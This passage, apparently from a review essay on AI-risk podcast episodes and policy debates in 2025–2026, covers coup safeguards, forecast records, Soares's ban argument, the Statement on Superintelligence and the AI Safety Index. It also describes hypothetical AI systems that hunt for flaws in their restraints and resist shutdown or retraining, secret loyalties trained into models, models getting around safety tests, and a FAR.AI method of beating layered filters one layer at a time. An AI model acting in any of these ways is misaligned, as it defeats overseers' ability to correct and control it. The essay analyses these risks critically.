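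Davidson proposes different safeguards for each route. To prevent singular loyalty, he wants Congress, the courts and the armed forces to agree on rules before the technology arrives. AI in government would have to follow the law and stay out of party politics, and different people would command different groups of military robots. To prevent secret loyalties, he wants security measures that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from tampering with a model's training. He wants an outside organisation to certify these measures, but he didn't think anyone was working on that yet. To prevent exclusive access, the law would require companies to share their most capable systems with outside testers and government cybersecurity teams. Nobody, including the chief executive, could use a system with all its safeguards switched off.

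Docker asked what would stop someone planning a coup from removing these safeguards. Davidson doesn't think anyone is planning one. He expects people to gather control gradually because it helps them get things done, so safeguards that don't interfere with ordinary work might last. This answer addresses gradual drift better than a deliberate plot, which a board, a court or Congress would still have to notice in time. If AI is moving too fast for those institutions, Davidson hopes the AI systems doing much of the work will refuse illegal orders and report them. That would help only if those systems were trustworthy when people handed the work over.

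Davidson thinks having several leading AI projects makes a coup harder, because their leaders would have to conspire. Several projects give less protection against misaligned AI, since companies that train their models in similar ways may make the same mistakes. Merging the projects could end the race that worries Kokotajlo, but would leave fewer people in control.

The other summer guests discussed how AI might affect the rest of society. Anders Sandberg talked about society after superintelligence on 11 July. On 31 July, Calum Chace compared workers to horses, whose numbers fell once engines could do their jobs. Esben Kran discussed security in a world with AGI on 22 August.

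### How the forecasts have fared

Most forecasters in 2025 expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

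| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
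| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI solves an open maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of a survey of AI researchers) | Apparently in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He was right that the main methods of improving AI would keep working, and that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. As of October 2026, AI has had no large effect on economic growth or employment. The robot-driven growth he discussed with Docker and the mass unemployment that worried Chace are still forecasts.

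Kokotajlo's group has revised its forecasts more than once. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small further changes.

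The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

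Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a research multiplier of 1.7, which put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

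The multiplier of 1.7 is an estimate for one company and is far below the 5 that Kokotajlo expects from a superhuman coder. In the scenario, that coder doesn't arrive until March 2027, so the later steps of his model remain untested, including the jump that would take people 95 years. If the new forecast is right, he was closer to the truth in April 2025 than in July, when he told Docker that his timelines were getting longer. Davidson's estimate covers 30 years and can't be checked yet.

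Kokotajlo had also told Docker that his group was writing a scenario about what people should do, rather than what they probably would do. It appeared in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out how governments could delay superintelligence. On a Lawfare podcast that August, Kokotajlo answered criticism of the plan from Davidson and others. By November his group no longer considered transparency enough and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

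## September to December 2025: calls for a ban and for scrutiny of AI companies

In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), released on 18 September, Nate Soares argues for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. This goes further than the pause that Kokotajlo's group called for more than a year later. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, and had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

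### Soares's argument

Soares starts by calling AI systems "grown not crafted", because engineers write the program that trains a model, but the training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody knows what most of them do. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, so the system can end up with goals nobody chose if those goals led to good behaviour during training. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it came with energy, and now they buy sweeteners that contain almost none. Soares also discussed such "alien drives" in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

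If Soares is right, developers have less control than they seem to. A company can train a chatbot to be polite, but its politeness is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with options it never had in training. Soares also thinks intelligence has thresholds, where a small improvement greatly changes what a system can do.

He uses computer security to show how hard the problem is. A program can work for millions of ordinary users and still have a flaw that an attacker finds by trying something its programmers never considered. Defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would look for flaws in its own restraints, and its developers would understand it far less well than programmers understand ordinary software.

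Programmers can usually fix a flaw after an attack, but Soares thinks nobody would get that chance with a superintelligence, because it could stop people from switching it off or retraining it. However often developers test weaker systems, good results don't show what a stronger one would do, because a weak system can't take over, whatever its goals are.

Soares concludes that one project anywhere could kill everyone, so a ban must cover every country. In the book, he and Yudkowsky propose that nobody should own more than eight of 2024's most advanced chips without international monitoring. Aguirre's reporting rule for running AI would start at about 1,000 comparable chips. The podcaster Jim Rutt discussed the terms of the proposed treaty with Soares, including a comparison with bans on enriching uranium. Rutt tentatively thinks the proposal is a mistake.

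The strongest reply is probably one that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must succeed on the first attempt once failure would be fatal, but argued that they can learn useful things before then. For example, researchers can study deception in weaker systems and use those systems to help with alignment. William MacAskill, a later guest on the podcast, made a related criticism of the book, which he thought assumed a sudden jump in ability, relied too much on evolution, and treated any misalignment as catastrophic.

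Much therefore depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. Christiano's reply is convincing if takeoff lasts years, but if it lasts weeks, there may be little time to apply the lessons. His reply is also a better argument that extinction isn't certain than that companies should carry on. In an interview for The Great Simplification (2025), Soares imagines engineers who offer to build a plane's landing gear during the flight and think they have an 80% chance of success. He says that nobody would board, and that even the optimists in AI put the chance that it kills everyone at about 10%.

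### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI launched its own call for a prohibition on 22 October, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, dated after the launch), requires only that it outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower bar that a system could pass much sooner.

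The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. Steve Bannon, who once worked for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. At least three of the podcast's guests from earlier in 2025 also signed: Kokotajlo, Jeffrey Ladish and Zvi Mowshowitz.

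The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000. Later totals conflict. The Statement's page listed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but a month earlier the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters had given the total as 134,015. The higher number may well be more current, but it is only safe to say that more than 70,000 people have signed.

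Soares backed the Statement, though he would have worded it differently. The Statement would prohibit only superintelligence itself. He wants to step in much earlier and stop the research that leads to it, because he argues that nobody would know in advance which system was going to be too capable. His proposal also depends on controlling the chips, while the Statement includes no means of enforcement. Public support, one of FLI's two conditions, wouldn't make a superintelligence any safer.

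Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Statement counterproductive, starting a dispute with Max Tegmark, FLI's president, that Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) describes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thinks a worldwide ban would need a global body with almost unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger the ban is meant to prevent. He also doesn't see how researchers could show that superintelligence was safe without doing much of the work the Statement would forbid. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to enforce.

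Tegmark is right that people can state a goal before they have a plan. But Ball's objection still applies to any plan that follows, and Soares's limit of eight chips suggests how intrusive one could be. Russell described the proposal more mildly in FLI's announcement, as a safety requirement and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

### What the poll measured

FLI published a poll with the Statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports the views of 2,000 US adults surveyed online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before giving their views. Both descriptions included benefits and risks, and the one of superhuman AI added that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to it within months or even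 weeks.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% thought developers should first prove it safe and controllable. FLI's publicity combined these two groups into a single figure of 64%. Another 16% would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business or as quickly as possible. Respondents were less opposed to expert-level AI. Only 17% thought nobody should ever develop it, while 40% wanted proof of safety first.

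Tegmark claimed at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", presumably by subtracting the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". The remaining 95% includes people with mixed views and people happy with ordinary commercial development. The three most popular approaches were also hard to reconcile: heavy regulation (73%), rules like those for medicines, and rules like those for software, which are usually much lighter. The public was clearly worried, but the poll is weaker evidence of support for any particular law.

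A later survey, AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters about trade-offs between policies. Most preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules at all. FLI's conditional prohibition falls between those two extremes, so the two polls don't contradict each other.

### Alternatives to a ban

Beatrice Erkers, who runs a programme on hopeful futures at the Foresight Institute, discussed two other routes with Docker on 26 September. One was a future built on tool AI, much as Aguirre proposes. The other was "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Its supporters want to speed up technology that helps defenders more than attackers and that no single authority controls, such as better vaccines, air filters and secure software. This approach needs less international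 agreement than tool AI, but defenders would have to keep up with attackers who also had better AI.

Adam Gleave's interview with Nathan Labenz, which the podcast reran on 3 October, was about defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards together. If three filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through all three, but as many as one in ten could get through if the filters share the same weakness.

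Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tested layered defences in 2025 by putting filters on both a model's inputs and its outputs. Standard attacks on the most dangerous subjects failed every time. When the researchers worked out how to beat each layer separately and combined those methods, they succeeded 71% of the time. A company can make this kind of attack harder by hiding which layer blocked a request. Layers are therefore useful against human misuse, but Soares would expect a superintelligence to find a way past all of them.

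MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, where Davidson also works, appeared on Future of Life Institute's *We’re Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* (2025) on 14 November. In his essay series *Better Futures*, he argues that people who think about the long term pay too much attention to survival and too little to how good the future will be. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but its future if it survives is only 10% as good as it could be, so the expected value is 8% of the best possible (0.8 × 0.1). Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, whereas making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

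The result depends on the starting numbers. If the chance of survival were only 5%, guaranteeing survival would be worth about twice as much as guaranteeing a perfect future for the survivors. Soares is at least that pessimistic, so he and MacAskill could agree on the formula and still choose opposite priorities. MacAskill's argument also requires that people today can predict and influence what later generations value, which is hard to show.

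### Whistleblowers, subpoenas and company races

The other autumn episodes on policy covered what companies were already doing. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, spoke on 7 November about staff who find a safety problem and don't know whom they can safely tell. He sees whistleblowing as a last resort when other oversight fails. California had passed a law in September protecting some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but most companies kept their whistleblowing policies secret. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to publish its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after journalists revealed terms restricting criticism of the company.

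Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had criticised OpenAI's plan to give its for-profit business more freedom. OpenAI sent him a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, in its court case with Elon Musk, who was suing over the plan. Johnston said it covered nearly everything he had about OpenAI's governance and investors, and denied that Musk funded his group. He discussed the subpoena and his wider campaign for transparency with Docker on 27 November.

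OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the company's side in October. He wrote that several groups had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with Musk. Those are legitimate questions in a lawsuit, but answering them doesn't obviously require a critic's wider correspondence. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly expressed unease.

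FLI reported that OpenAI had also subpoenaed FLI and its president, and called the subpoenas retaliation. Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had more reason to ask FLI about his money than to ask the Midas Project. Docker, an FLI employee, was interviewing Johnston about a dispute that involved FLI.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks competition weakens even the safeguards that companies want. A company that stops for more testing can lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. In the episode *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, released on 12 December, he and Docker discussed this race and how models can get around safety tests. They also discussed international rules and audits that might apply before anyone trains a superintelligent model, so that no company would have to slow down alone.

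### The AI Safety Index

FLI grades companies on many of the same issues. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), released in December, FLI staff collected public evidence up to 8 November and sent the companies a survey. Eight outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, using 35 indicators, which each expert could weight as they chose. FLI averaged the grades on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0. The July edition had six experts and 33 indicators.

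| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Existential safety, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | D |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | D |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | D |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | F |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F |
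| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | F |

The existential safety grade covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people, and the eight experts found no explicit plan at any company. Russell, one of the experts, wanted proof that the yearly risk of losing control was below one in a hundred million, the standard he cited for nuclear reactors. He said companies admitted to risks as high as one in three.

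Small changes between editions don't mean much, because the panel and the indicators changed too. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled even though the company still had no published safety framework and hadn't answered FLI's survey. FLI also isn't a neutral examiner, since one indicator was whether a company had endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence and another was whether it had taken part in the survey. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much either indicator affected the results. Neither is likely to explain the failing grades for existential safety, which the experts gave separately.

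OpenAI replied that it worked with independent experts on safeguards and tested its models rigorously, according to Newswav's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. Google pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for identifying and reducing severe risks. Neither reply gave a plan for controlling superintelligence.

Later findings supported Adler's warning about competition. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. Koch's concerns about secrecy also remained relevant. The index rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable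 but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Losing influence without a takeover

A ban on superintelligence might not prevent the dangers that Luke Drago and David Duvenaud describe, which could come from AI that is only about as capable as people. On 10 September, Docker interviewed Drago, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* with Rudolf Laine. The title refers to the resource curse. A government that lives on oil money depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, so it has less reason to educate them or give them a say. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on companies and governments everywhere. Norway escaped the curse partly because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and Drago and Laine want countries to strengthen theirs before AI replaces most workers. They also want more people to own and control AI.

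Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, takes the argument further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, each institution can drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. Each change also makes the next one harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer employ many people could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour automation, and voters who had lost their incomes would find it harder to oppose those laws.

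Drago mainly fears that the powerful will stop needing everyone else. Duvenaud thinks even the powerful could lose control, since competition would push them to hand more decisions to AI. On 23 December he and Docker discussed how property rights might erode. This matters because many people hope to live on shares or a basic income once wages disappear, and property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. They also discussed why aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular.

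Making each AI obedient wouldn't solve this, because most people could still lose influence even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. This loss of influence also doesn't require a plot, unlike the coups Davidson describes. But people can keep political power after they stop working. In many countries, for example, politicians eagerly court pensioners. This is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves.

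### The ban in 2026

The podcast returned to the idea of a ban in 2026, but not often. On 20 February, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a global prohibition on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans, and compared the industry's lobbying with that of tobacco companies. Of the year's first 15 episodes listed by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), only his had a ban as its main subject. The others included several on AI companions and children, two on cancer research, and one in which Aguirre returned to argue for tools. FLI itself kept asking for restrictions. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written after a group of heads of state called for control of the most advanced AI, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), urged immediate limits on companies' use of AI to improve AI.
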